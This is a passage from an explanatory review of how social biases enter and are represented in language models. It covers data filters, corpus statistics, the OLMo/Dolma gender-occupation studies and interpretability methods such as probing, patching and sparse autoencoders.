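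C4's block list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For people from postcolonial countries or minorities, the figures were 3.0% for women and 1.6% for men. The block list disproportionately affected some occupations, and among Western women the most frequently removed occupation was pornographic actor. The toxicity classifiers removed less than 1% of mentions in every group.

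Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters for harmful text systematically reduce the representation of women. The block list clearly lowers women's share of mentions, but only slightly, from 21.5% to 21.2% when the retention formula is applied to their counts. Quality filters had a larger effect in the opposite direction. One that used OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, removed about 44% of mentions of men and 33% of mentions of women, which would raise women's share to 24.7%. Using both filters would probably leave women with a higher share of mentions than in the unfiltered text.

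Quality filters were also poor at removing toxic text. The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful. Flagged sentences therefore made up a larger share of the text after filtering than before.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues extended this work to four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs for harmful content. C4's block list flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people, compared with 48.5% for cisgender people, and 61.4% of sentences mentioning women, compared with 47.3% for men. It flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning Central Americans.

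These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, so they do not measure how likely an ordinary sentence about a transgender person or a Central American is to be removed. Of the sentences about Central Americans that any filter flagged, the block list flagged 99.3%. The researchers' claim that filters flag these groups too often may be correct, but testing it would require rates for all sentences, including those that passed every filter.

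The guardrails flagged many of the same sentences as the block list, and all three also flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people. Filters could therefore remove text about a group before training, and guardrails could block answers about the same group afterwards. Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. The sample deliberately included many cases where the systems disagreed, so typical error rates are probably lower.

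### The case for filtering

Raw web text contains a lot of spam, boilerplate and abuse, and removing it helps models learn. Nait Saada and colleagues trained small models on increasingly strict selections of a web corpus. Accuracy on science questions generally rose as the filter became stricter, although with one reference set, made up of mathematical pages, the selection eventually became too narrow.

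Nait Saada and colleagues explain the models' gains mainly by the removal of bad pages. Greater similarity between the training text and the reference set does not explain them, because some of the models predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on unfiltered data did. The researchers also found that the classifier's measure of quality was close to a measure of similarity in style or subject. More lenient filters may therefore be workable. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a corpus of openly licensed and public domain text, filtered by a quality classifier with an "extremely low threshold" intended to remove only noisy web pages. A lenient filter may still lead to lower benchmark accuracy than a strict one.

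Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues cite experiments by Longpre and colleagues (2024) in which filtering out toxic text made models less likely to produce unsafe text but lowered their benchmark scores. Stranisci and Hardmeier add that it made models worse at recognising toxic text.

None of the audits of dialect, geography or gender compared how models trained with and without a filter treated each group. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models but measured overall accuracy. Researchers who compare the bias of models trained on different data recipes come closer to testing the effect of filtering on each group. Developers have little incentive to notice a loss of dialect text, because they often choose filters by benchmark scores. As Deas and colleagues point out, those benchmarks draw on sources such as academic exams and video captions, which are unlikely to contain African American English.

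## How word patterns become learned associations

A model lowers its loss by learning any pattern in the filtered text that helps it predict the next token, whether the pattern comes from grammar, facts or the way people write about women and men.

### Matching the corpus's frequencies

Take a context such as "The nurse said that". Let q(t) be the fraction of cases in which token t comes next in the corpus, and m(t) the probability that the model gives to t. The average loss in that context is

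−Σ_t q(t) ln m(t) = −Σ_t q(t) ln q(t) + Σ_t q(t) ln [q(t) / m(t)]

The first term on the right depends only on the corpus, so training cannot change it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the model's probabilities equal the corpus's frequencies and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the probabilities match the frequencies. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) includes this standard result as a proposition.

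Suppose "she" comes next 71% of the time and "he" 29%. A model that assigns exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 0.60. A model that treats the pronouns as equally likely has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives "she" 90% has a loss of 0.74. Training thus pushes a model towards the association in its corpus but penalises exaggerating it.

Real models only approximate this optimum. A short context may recur many times with different continuations. *Efficient Training of Language Models with Compact and Consistent Next Token Distributions* (2024) gives the example of "The United". Most longer contexts occur once or never, so the model has to combine evidence from similar ones. After training on many sentences that pair "nurse" with "she", the model will tend to predict "she" in a new sentence about a nurse.

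### Measuring an association

Raw counts of word pairs can mislead, because some words are common everywhere. Pointwise mutual information corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 sentences contain "nurse", 3,000 contain "she" and 5,000 contain "he". If the words were unrelated, about 30 sentences would contain both "nurse" and "she", and about 50 would contain both "nurse" and "he". The actual counts are 60 and 25. "Nurse" therefore occurs with "she" twice as often as expected, a score of +1 bit, and with "he" half as often as expected, a score of −1 bit.

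If no sentence contains both pronouns, "she" appears in 60 of the 85 nurse sentences that have one, or 71%. A model learns to reproduce this share, not the score. The score for "she" can be positive even when "he" is more common in the nurse sentences. With counts of 40 for "she" and 45 for "he", it would be about +0.4 bits, because "she" is the rarer word overall, but a model that matched the corpus would write "he" slightly more often. The score is also unstable for rare words. A job title that occurs in only one sentence, alongside "she", would score +1.7 bits, which is higher than the score for "nurse", even though "nurse" appears with "she" in 60 sentences.

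Researchers first found these learned associations in word embeddings, which are fixed lists of numbers that a program computes for each word from the words around it. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) named a paper after their best-known example, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) tested whether words for one group lay closer to certain attributes than words for another group did. They found biases like those psychologists measure in people. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* that removing gender directions from embeddings mostly hid the associations. Many researchers now measure bias in what a model writes instead of in its embeddings.

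### How a majority can become a certainty

A model that has learned the 71% share exactly may still write "she" more than 71% of the time, depending on how a program chooses words from the model's probabilities. If the program always picks the likelier pronoun, it writes "she" for every nurse. Sampling according to the probabilities preserves the share, but many applications sample at a "temperature" τ below 1, which means raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling. The 71% becomes about 78% at τ = 0.7 and about 86% at τ = 0.5.

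Some models behave almost as if they always picked the likelier option. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had four models write thousands of profiles of fictional workers in each of 41 US occupations. In the median occupation, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium gave every worker the same gender, while the most common gender made up 99% of GPT-4's workers and 89% of Gemini 2.5's. The researchers used default sampling settings, which usually leave some randomness, so the models probably already gave one gender a much higher probability before sampling. A model that answers each request separately may also describe a typical worker every time, which is harmless for one user but produces an implausible population over thousands of requests.

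In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the model's majority gender was the minority in US labour statistics. In 20 of these, the model made most workers women in a mostly male occupation. Women are 23% of US chefs, but all four models made most chefs women. The researchers suggest that some developers overcorrected when trying to increase diversity. The study compared outputs with the workforce, not with training text, so its results show concentration but not how much of it the models added beyond what was in that text.

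The transformer architecture behind most language models may also amplify small differences in the data. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) analyses transformers as recommender systems, which predict a user's next choice, and derives conditions under which a slightly more frequent item gets disproportionately more exposure. The argument is theoretical and concerns products and videos, so it establishes a possible mechanism but does not show an effect on pronouns.

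### What people leave out

Even if every group wrote in proportion to its numbers, text would give a distorted picture of the world, because people tend to write down the unusual and omit the obvious. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) named this distortion reporting bias in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, they found "murdered" 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" was about 15 times as common as "was on time". Plane crashes appeared more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes that year.

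People mention "a man with one leg" but seldom "a man with two legs". One explanation is the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which is that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Another is that people write more about things that interest them.

The same habit affects text about social groups. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) found that captions in LAION, the dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, stated the person's gender for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. If 10% of the mechanics in a set of photographs were women, then at those rates women would make up 0.10 × 0.68 / (0.10 × 0.68 + 0.90 × 0.30), or about 20%, of the mechanics whose captions state a gender. They would make up about 5% of those whose captions just say "mechanic".

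When a prompt says only "a mechanic", an image model draws mostly on training captions that don't state a gender, so its output may look more biased than the training data as a whole. Seshadri and colleagues found this effect in a study of 62 occupations. At first, Stable Diffusion's images appeared to be 12.6 percentage points further from an even gender split than its training images. The difference fell to 8.7 points when the researchers excluded captions that stated a gender, and to 4.4 points when they also chose captions worded like their prompts. It almost disappeared when they used the training captions themselves as prompts. Stable Diffusion is an old image model, but the same problem arises whenever researchers compare prompts that omit gender with training text that often mentions it.

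A larger corpus does not necessarily fix reporting bias. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, estimated that only 0.1% of LAION captions describe where objects are in relation to each other. Models trained on such captions answered spatial questions poorly, and neither more data nor larger models solved the problem. Adding captions translated from other languages did not help either, which suggests that speakers of many languages omit the same things. But annotators whose guidelines asked for more detail mentioned counts and positions two to three times as often for the same images.

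Model size helped more in a text-only test. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the typical colours of objects and found that very large models overcame some of the bias that smaller ones amplified. One possible reason is that text reveals obvious facts indirectly. Gordon and Van Durme give the example "Both my legs hurt", which presupposes that people normally have two legs. A model that can use such clues depends less on how often writers state a fact outright.

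### Gender and occupation from corpus to output

To compare a language model with its own training text, researchers need access to both. The Allen Institute for AI released its OLMo 7B model along with Dolma, its training corpus of about three trillion tokens. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) used both to trace gender associations for 220 occupations.

One study sampled 100,000 Dolma documents mentioning each occupation, then counted gendered words such as "she" and "husband" in the sentences that named the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. Homemaker had the highest female share, at 84.8%.

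The researchers then gave 23 prompts per occupation to the base model and two tuned versions. OLMo 7B SFT was trained further on example answers, and OLMo 7B Instruct was also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They used four sampling settings and collected 50 responses for each combination, more than three million in total. They kept only the responses that used words for a single gender.

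The stereotype score is the distance between the observed gender shares and an even split, averaged over occupations. With two genders, a score of 0.25 means an average split of 75 to 25, whichever gender has the larger share in each occupation.

| Text | Stereotype score | Average split | Average change in women's share from Dolma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma sample | 0.25 | 75–25 | – |
| OLMo 7B (base) | 0.35 | 85–15 | −8.5 points |
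| OLMo 7B SFT | 0.21 | 71–29 | +10.5 points |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | 0.25 | 75–25 | +27.1 points |

The base model's output followed the corpus closely but leaned further towards men. The Instruct model had the same overall score as the corpus, but it made women the majority in most occupations. In architecture and engineering, for example, the corpus score of 0.31 means that about 19% of the gendered words were female. The Instruct model raised that share by 51 percentage points, to about 70%, which gives a score of 0.20. Tuning had reversed the imbalance, but an auditor who saw only the scores would conclude that it had reduced the imbalance by a third.

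Thaler and colleagues also compared the shares with US labour statistics. In most occupations, women had a smaller share in Dolma than in the workforce, and the base model reduced it further. The SFT model came closer to the workforce, while the Instruct model overshot it. Differences between jobs remained, and the Instruct model raised women's share by 51 points in architecture and engineering but only 10 points in construction. A model that matched the workforce exactly would still have a high stereotype score, since many jobs are far from evenly split between women and men.

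Part of the base model's apparent amplification may come from the method. The corpus counts included sentences that state a gender, such as ones about a "female engineer", whereas the prompts left gender open. The same mismatch inflated Seshadri and colleagues' first estimate. Discarding responses with words for both genders may also have added to the apparent amplification, since such mixed sentences in the corpus move the count towards an even split. Neither the sampling settings, which included plain sampling from the model's own probabilities, nor the type of prompt made much practical difference.

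Differences in prompting also weaken the comparison between base and tuned models. The base model completed fragments such as "The [occupation] works", while the tuned models followed instructions such as "Describe a specific person who is a/n [occupation]". Some of the shift towards women could therefore come from asking for a personal description. Thaler and colleagues used different prompts because the base model could not respond coherently to instructions.

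### Whether the tuning data explains the shift

The tuned models' output had a female majority, but their tuning data leaned male, so the models did not simply copy its frequencies. In the example answers used for OLMo 7B SFT, 61% of the gendered words near occupations were male. These answers were more balanced than Dolma, which Thaler and colleagues think may explain the SFT model's output. The preference data for the Instruct model also leaned male, by 12.8% in the preferred answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. Thaler and colleagues suggest that training away from the rejected answers increased the number of women. This is plausible, because preference training uses the difference between two answers, but they did not test it by changing the data.

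A follow-up study of a newer model makes it less likely that word frequency alone explains gender associations. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had versions of OLMo 3 write stories about workers from prompts that didn't specify gender. Training on example answers more than doubled the odds that the model would make a worker female. In those examples, female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and mentions of most of the 15 occupations studied were predominantly male.

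The base version of OLMo 3 also differed from its predecessor, OLMo 7B. It overrepresented women relative to the US workforce in nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues checked, whereas the base version of OLMo 7B leaned towards men. They did not count gendered words in OLMo 3's pretraining corpus, so the change could come from the text, the prompts or both.

### From correlation to cause

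A base model learns only from its corpus, so its associations with gender must come from there. It is harder to find which patterns in the text produce them. "Nurse" may become linked to "she" through sentences that contain both words, or through other words that often appear with each of them.

Thaler and colleagues' counts measure the first route imperfectly. With 100,000 documents, chance error is probably small if the search tool returned a fair sample. Counting errors are more serious. For example, in the sentence "She went to see the doctor", from *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021), "she" is not the doctor. The word lists also cover only two genders and omit first names. The choice of words can change the result considerably. In tests of the Gopher model, *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports much lower gender bias with just "male" and "female" than with a longer list of gendered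 words.

Even so, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports that simple co-occurrence counts account for 60–70% of the gender bias in two image-text models. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) found positive correlations between such counts and most types of bias in two language models. The first paper also points to indirect links, where a word gains an association from other words that often appear near it.

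Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, tested the causal claim by changing the training text. They took early versions of OLMo 2 with 1 and 7 billion parameters and found professions for which the models showed a gender bias. In the next stretch of training text, they swapped the pronouns in documents that mentioned those professions, changing "he" to "she" for mostly male jobs and "she" to "he" for mostly female ones. They then repeated that part of the training with the changed text, using the original text as a comparison.

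The test used pairs of sentences that differed only in the pronoun, such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and the same sentence with "he". The models had to identify whom the pronoun referred to. Before the swap, they did better when the pronoun matched the stereotype. Swapping the pronouns narrowed this gap in both models, for both mostly male and mostly female professions.

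This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because only the pronouns in the selected documents changed. But the experiment covers only a short, early part of training and one kind of test. Nadkarni and colleagues also say that word pairs are not the only cause. In a similar experiment on facts such as the capital of France, they replaced every document in the latest batch that mentioned both "Paris" and "France", or the equivalent pair for another fact. Accuracy fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always gave the most common answer. Learning stopped completely only when they replaced every document that mentioned either word. If social associations behave the same way, balancing the pronouns around each job title would weaken the associations but not remove them.

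## How researchers look for social information inside a model

A model stores the associations it learns in its parameters. Because there are too many parameters to interpret one by one, researchers study the activations the model computes for particular prompts. This requires access to the model's internals, so most of this work uses models whose parameters anyone can download.

Take two prompts that differ only in a name. One reads "Emily applied for the job. Should we interview her? Answer:" and the other has "Lakisha", a name more common among Black Americans. Suppose a model gives "Yes" 75% and "No" 25% for Emily, but 60% and 40% for Lakisha. A convenient measure of the output is

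y = ln [p(Yes) / p(No)]

This is 1.10 for Emily and 0.41 for Lakisha. The gap of 0.69 means the name affects the answer, but it doesn't show which activations carry the effect. It also doesn't show whether the model is responding to race or to something else names suggest, such as age or class.

### Reading a group from activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. To build one for this example, researchers would collect many prompts with different names, label each name by the group it is typical of, and record the activation h at one layer and one token. They would then fit weights w and a constant b so that

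p(group | h) = σ(w · h + b)

matches the labels as closely as possible. Here w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and σ converts any number into a probability. The output is the probe's accuracy on prompts that it did not see in training.

High accuracy means the group can be decoded from the activation. This is a modest finding at the name's own token, because a model has to represent the words it reads. It is more interesting at the last token, where the model computes its answer. Information about the name can only get there through attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens.

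A probe can also succeed for the wrong reasons. If the names in one group are rarer, for example, the probe may be detecting rarity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a check that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. Researchers give the inputs random labels and train the same kind of probe to predict them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. If the accuracies are 92% and 88%, the probe is probably memorising names. Low accuracy is also hard to interpret, since the information may be present in a form that a simple probe misses.

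A difference-of-means direction needs the same labelled prompts but no training:

v = mean(h | names like Lakisha) − mean(h | names like Emily)

The output is a direction v, and h · v measures how far a new activation h lies along it. If these scores separate the two sets of names, the difference between the sets can be decoded, which is the same conclusion a probe supports. The direction includes everything that differs on average between the two sets, so it will mix race with class or age unless the researchers balance the names for those too.

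Decoding is enough for some purposes, such as auditing whether a model has inferred a user's ethnicity. Barez and colleagues consider probes appropriate for this, but they advise against concluding from a probe that the model uses the information, because later layers may not use it.

### Changing activations to see whether they matter

Steering tests use directly. Researchers run the prompt about Emily, add a multiple α of the direction to the activation at one layer, and let the model finish its computation:

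h̃ = h + αv

The output is the change in y. If y drops from 1.10 towards 0.41, and random directions of the same length have no such effect, something along v influences the answer. The direction can instead come from the weights of a linear probe. Some researchers also use steering to try to reduce bias.

Amnesic probing does the reverse and removes the information. It subtracts the part of the activation that lies along the probe's weights:

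h̃ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w

If the answers for Emily and Lakisha then move closer together, the removed information contributed to the gap. If nothing changes, the model may still be using the information, because it can store a second copy elsewhere.

Both tests can mislead. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that works on one task or model may fail on another, and that adding it can change several features at once. A successful test therefore shows that the direction influences the model, but not how it does so.

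There is good evidence that being able to decode information from a model's activations does not reliably show whether the model uses it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe for whether a statement is true and looked for the features that affected the model's behaviour. Features chosen by how they activate changed the behaviour nearly three times as often as features chosen by how closely they align with the probe. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects and found some activations that revealed the count but had no effect on the answer, and others that changed the answer even though a probe could read little from them.

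A steering experiment can fail because the probe found the wrong direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) probed Llama-2-7B for the birth years of named people, which earlier researchers had already managed to steer. Since a working direction exists for birth years, a probe that fails to steer them has found the wrong one. The same could happen with a probe for race, so one failed steering experiment is weak evidence that a model ignores race.

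### Causal tracing

Causal tracing looks for the particular activations that carry an effect. It takes three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt about Emily, and the researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they damage the name, usually by adding random noise to its first activation.
3. In the patched run, they repeat the corrupted run but restore one activation from the clean run.

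They then calculate the normalised indirect effect, which is the share of the lost output that the restored activation brings back:

normalised indirect effect = (y_patched − y_corrupted) / (y_clean − y_corrupted)

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses this procedure and calls the result percentage recovery. A related method, activation patching, uses a second ordinary prompt instead of noise. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of pairing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "The Colosseum is in". For the job prompts, the second run would use "Lakisha", where y is 0.41. If copying one activation from the "Emily" run into the "Lakisha" run raises the probability of "Yes" to 70%, y becomes 0.85 and the effect is (0.85 − 0.41) / (1.10 − 0.41), or about 0.64. The two names should have the same number of tokens so that the positions line up.

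A value near 1 means this activation is enough to restore the answer in this context. A value near 0 means it is not enough by itself, though it may still matter in combination with others. The values for different activations need not add up to 1, because the same information can pass through several of them in turn.

The meaning of a high value depends on its location. Restoring the name's activation in the first layer amounts to putting "Emily" back into the prompt, so it will recover nearly the whole effect. Researchers therefore test every layer and token to find where the effect moves from the name to the end of the prompt. Each test takes a separate run, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a faster approximation that first narrows down which layers and tokens to test.

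Probing and patching can support each other. *It's How You Ask* (2026) applied both to prompts written in styles associated with different genders. Probes could detect the style as early as layer 1 and performed best at layer 5, while patching changed the output most in layers 0 to 7. This overlap makes it more likely that the model uses what the probes detected, but the patching measured how much the output changed, not whether it became more biased.

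### Gender bias in GPT-2

Causal analysis of gender bias in language models began with Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*. They borrowed the idea of a mediator from causal inference. For instance, a drug may cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which then affects their recovery. The drug affects recovery both directly and indirectly through the aspirin, which is the mediator. In a language model, the text corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or attention head corresponds to the aspirin.

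Their measure of bias was the probability of the counter-stereotypical word divided by that of the stereotypical one. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that", the figures were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect of the change is

total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1

or about 93. To get the indirect effect of a neuron, the researchers kept "nurse" in the prompt but gave the neuron the value it has after "man". To get the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but held the neuron at its "nurse" value.

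Across 2,873 such prompts, the total effect averaged 112 in the small version of GPT-2 and 0.12 in a copy with random parameters, so training produced nearly all of it. Changing about 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of changing all of them, and most of these were in the word embeddings and the first layer.

The researchers studied attention with sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which a model could continue with "was caring" or "was screaming". Changing 10 of the 144 attention heads, mainly in the middle layers, had as much effect as changing all of them. A longer version of the paper, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), reports similar patterns in other models, though the patterns were weaker in models trained to fill in missing words.

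The total effect mixes stereotypes with ordinary knowledge of gender. A model equally likely to write "he" and "she" after "The nurse said that" would still have a total effect of about 12 in this example, because any competent model writes "he" after "the man". Some of the neurons and heads may therefore process gender in general rather than stereotypes specifically. Prompts about Emily and Lakisha avoid this problem, since neither name should change the answer.

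### Information that a model barely uses

In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) tested whether a model's internal representation of demographic groups affects its answers to opinion surveys. The prompts described 169 groups, each combining two attributes, such as Asian and Hindu. For each pair of groups, Robbani compared the distance between Mistral-7B's activations for the two groups with the distance between real people's answers to Pew surveys. The two distances correlated fairly well in some attention heads, reaching up to 0.63 after correcting for the choice of the best head. The correlation was weakest for groups defined by race and religion.

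The model's answers hardly depended on any of this. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt shifted the predicted answers by about 0.004, compared with an average error of 0.37. In one example, adults under 30 and those aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 points in the real survey but by only 1.7 points in the model's predictions.

Patching gave similar results. Robbani replaced the output of all 32 heads in one layer with their output for another group. At layer 11, which he had chosen in advance, only the groups defined by race and political ideology showed an effect that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. These were among the groups whose internal representations matched the surveys least closely. One patch for religion and party appeared to recover 170% of the total effect, but this was not statistically significant, and the total effect was only 0.002, which is too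 small a denominator to give a stable percentage.

The patching covered only one model, and because it changed one layer at a time, it could have missed information that the model stores across several layers. Even so, the study gives good reason not to treat a successful probe as evidence of biased behaviour. A probe on one head predicted the survey answers 21–31% more accurately than the model's own answers did. A simple baseline that ignored the group and averaged other groups' real answers to the same question did better still, which means that much of what the probe had learned was about the questions rather than the groups.

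### Neurons linked to race and ethnicity

Neuron attribution asks which individual neurons contribute to a direction. Each layer contains a block of neurons, known as an MLP. Neuron j computes one number a_j(x) for the input x and adds that multiple of a fixed list of numbers v_j to the layer's output:

MLP(x) = Σ_j a_j(x) v_j

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, trained a probe for each racial or ethnic group and compared its weights w with each neuron's v_j using cosine similarity:

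score(j) = (w · v_j) / (‖w‖ ‖v_j‖)

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. A score near 1 means that the neuron pushes activations in the probe's direction whenever a_j is positive. To interpret a neuron, they multiplied v_j by the matrix that the model uses to turn its last activations into scores for tokens. This technique, the logit lens, gives a list of tokens that the neuron makes more likely. For Emily and Lakisha, researchers could check whether such a neuron has different values for the two names and then change it to see whether the gap in y shrinks. The score alone shows only what the neuron would add to the activation.

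Hu and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their first dataset was ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated statements about minorities, many of them toxic. Probes distinguished text about Asian, Black, Latino and Native American people with accuracies of 74.9% to 78.0%. Because such statements often name their target, the probes may have relied on little more than the group's name. The statements are also about these groups rather than by their members.

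Hu and colleagues ranked the neurons in the last four layers by score and, from the top 20, kept those that promoted tokens clearly related to the racial or ethnic group. In Llama, one neuron linked to Asian people promoted "China" and "Beijing", and another promoted surnames such as "Huang" and "Wang". Several neurons linked to Latino people promoted "Spanish". In all three models, a neuron linked to Native Americans promoted "colonial". The researchers conclude that models represent race and ethnicity across many units tied to geography, language, culture and stereotypes.

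The full token lists are messier than this suggests. Llama's "colonial" neuron also promotes "Colonel", "Colin" and "colon", so it may reflect spelling as much as history. The 20 tokens closest to Qwen's probe direction for Black people include "Rudd" and "setError", and none has an obvious connection to the group. The neurons also did not respond reliably to text about their own group. The neurons for Latino people did in Qwen and Llama, but those for Asian and Native American people often responded weakly or negatively.

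The second dataset, C-REACT, consists of sentences from real clinical notes. Some state a patient's race directly, while others only hint at it, for example by noting that the patient needed a Spanish interpreter. Probes reached 90–94% accuracy on direct mentions and 76–82% on indirect ones. The probes for direct mentions led to neurons for words such as "Asian" and "African", and those for indirect mentions led mostly to neurons for countries and languages.

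Hu and colleagues then asked each model to infer patients' race from the indirect mentions. Llama labelled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. Qwen made the same mistake 27 times, while Mistral's most common error was labelling white patients as Black, which it did 16 times. To test whether the neurons were responsible, the researchers multiplied positive activations by −5 and negative ones by 5, so that each neuron pushed strongly against its usual direction.

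Reversing the neurons from the direct probes removed the original wrong label from every misclassified patient. Qwen then answered correctly every time, Llama about 80% of the time and Mistral 75%. Reversing the neurons from the indirect probes worked less well. Some patients kept the wrong label, even in Llama, where the indirect neurons for Asian people had been more active than the direct ones. Larger multipliers did not solve the problem. With a multiplier of 20, Qwen failed to give a valid answer 63% of the time.

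These results show that the neurons can change the answer, but they are weaker evidence about why the models made the mistakes. Reversing a neuron near the end of the model that promotes the word "Asian" will make that answer less likely for any patient. A fuller test would check whether the same change makes the model mislabel Asian patients. Two of the three models had also made very few of these errors. Hu and colleagues reasonably conclude that editing a small set of neurons is not enough to control the bias.

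### Sparse autoencoders

One neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that models represent more features than they have neurons, so the features have to share. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on a large number of activations from one layer. An encoder turns each activation h into a longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from it:

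z = E(h), ĥ = D(z)

Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i |z_i|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises having many active features, and λ sets the balance between them. Some versions instead keep only a fixed number of the largest features. The resulting features have no labels, so researchers name each one by looking at the text that activates it most.

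For the job prompts, researchers would compare the features that each name activates. Both names might activate a feature for women's names, and only Lakisha might also activate one for names common among Black Americans. This would suggest which distinctions the model makes, and researchers wouldn't have to choose a group in advance, as they do with a probe. To test whether the second feature affects the answer, they would switch it off and measure y again.

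Barez and colleagues list several weaknesses of autoencoders. A specific feature can take over part of a general one, so a feature for Black American names might not respond to "Lakisha" if the autoencoder has a separate feature for that name. Two training runs of the same autoencoder from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features, and rare features vary most. Features for people who seldom appear in the text are therefore probably among the least reliable.

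### A model trained on 37 novels

Researchers usually interpret features without knowing what text the model was trained on. Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, avoided this by training a small model on 37 novels (about 7.6 million tokens) by ten women, including Jane Austen, the Brontë sisters and George Eliot. The model could imitate the novels' dialogue but lost coherence in longer passages.

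The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder for each of the model's eight layers, allowing 50 active features at a time. They also wrote 665 short prompts and labelled them with 11 concepts, such as female, male, marriage, wealth and duty. A feature counted as a detector for a concept if it was active more often in prompts with that concept than in others. They ranked the detectors by average precision, which is 1 if a feature responds more strongly to every prompt with the concept than to any prompt without it.

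The number of selective features rose from four in the first layer to 147 in the seventh. The best one, a detector for "male", had an average precision of 0.74, but the mean for each layer was only 0.22 to 0.27. Gender, family and marriage formed a stable cluster throughout the model. In the last layer, marriage was closely linked to society and wealth but only weakly to love. Mahran and Simbeck point out that the novels often treat marriage as an economic matter, as when a character in *Pride and Prejudice* accepts a proposal for financial security.

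This is more of a check than is possible in most studies, but it is a loose one, because Mahran and Simbeck compared the features with literary scholarship and scenes from the novels and did not count how often the concepts occur together in the text. Some links may also come from their prompts. For example, they labelled "His wife" as male, female and marriage, so a feature that responds to it will appear to connect all three. They acknowledge that their choice of concepts shaped the results. They also did not test whether switching features off changed the model's writing.

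### From a representation back to its writers

Such a comparison is rarely possible for large models. Most commercial developers keep their training corpora private, and the corpora are too large to read. Even Dolma, which is public, has roughly 400,000 times as many tokens as the 37 novels. Researchers can search an open corpus for passages that match a model's output, or estimate which training documents most influenced that output, but the documents seldom include information about who wrote them. Mahran and Simbeck knew that the novelists were women because they had chosen the books. They could not tell this from the features, and without a second model trained on novels by men, they could not tell which patterns came from women's writing and which from the period.

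None of the tools in this section can identify the writers behind a representation. A model learns from the combined text of all groups, and a phrase can have the same overall frequency no matter which group uses it. Suppose group A writes 90% of the sentences in a corpus and group B writes 10%. If A uses an insulting phrase about B once per million of its own sentences and B never uses it, the phrase appears 0.9 times per million sentences overall. The overall frequency is the same if only B uses the phrase, as a joke, nine times per million of its own sentences. Context may help the model tell the two uses apart, but a probe or feature for the phrase would not show who had written it.

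The tools cannot show which speakers are missing from the training text either. They analyse activations for prompts that researchers supply, so researchers will not notice that a dialect is missing if they never test it. Even when they do test a dialect, a probe may detect it from a few unusual spellings although the training text contains almost nothing by its speakers. If the probe fails, the cause could be a lack of training text, a poor probe or a model that processes the dialect like any other English. Researchers need information about the corpus to find out which.

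## When bias is learned and what later training changes

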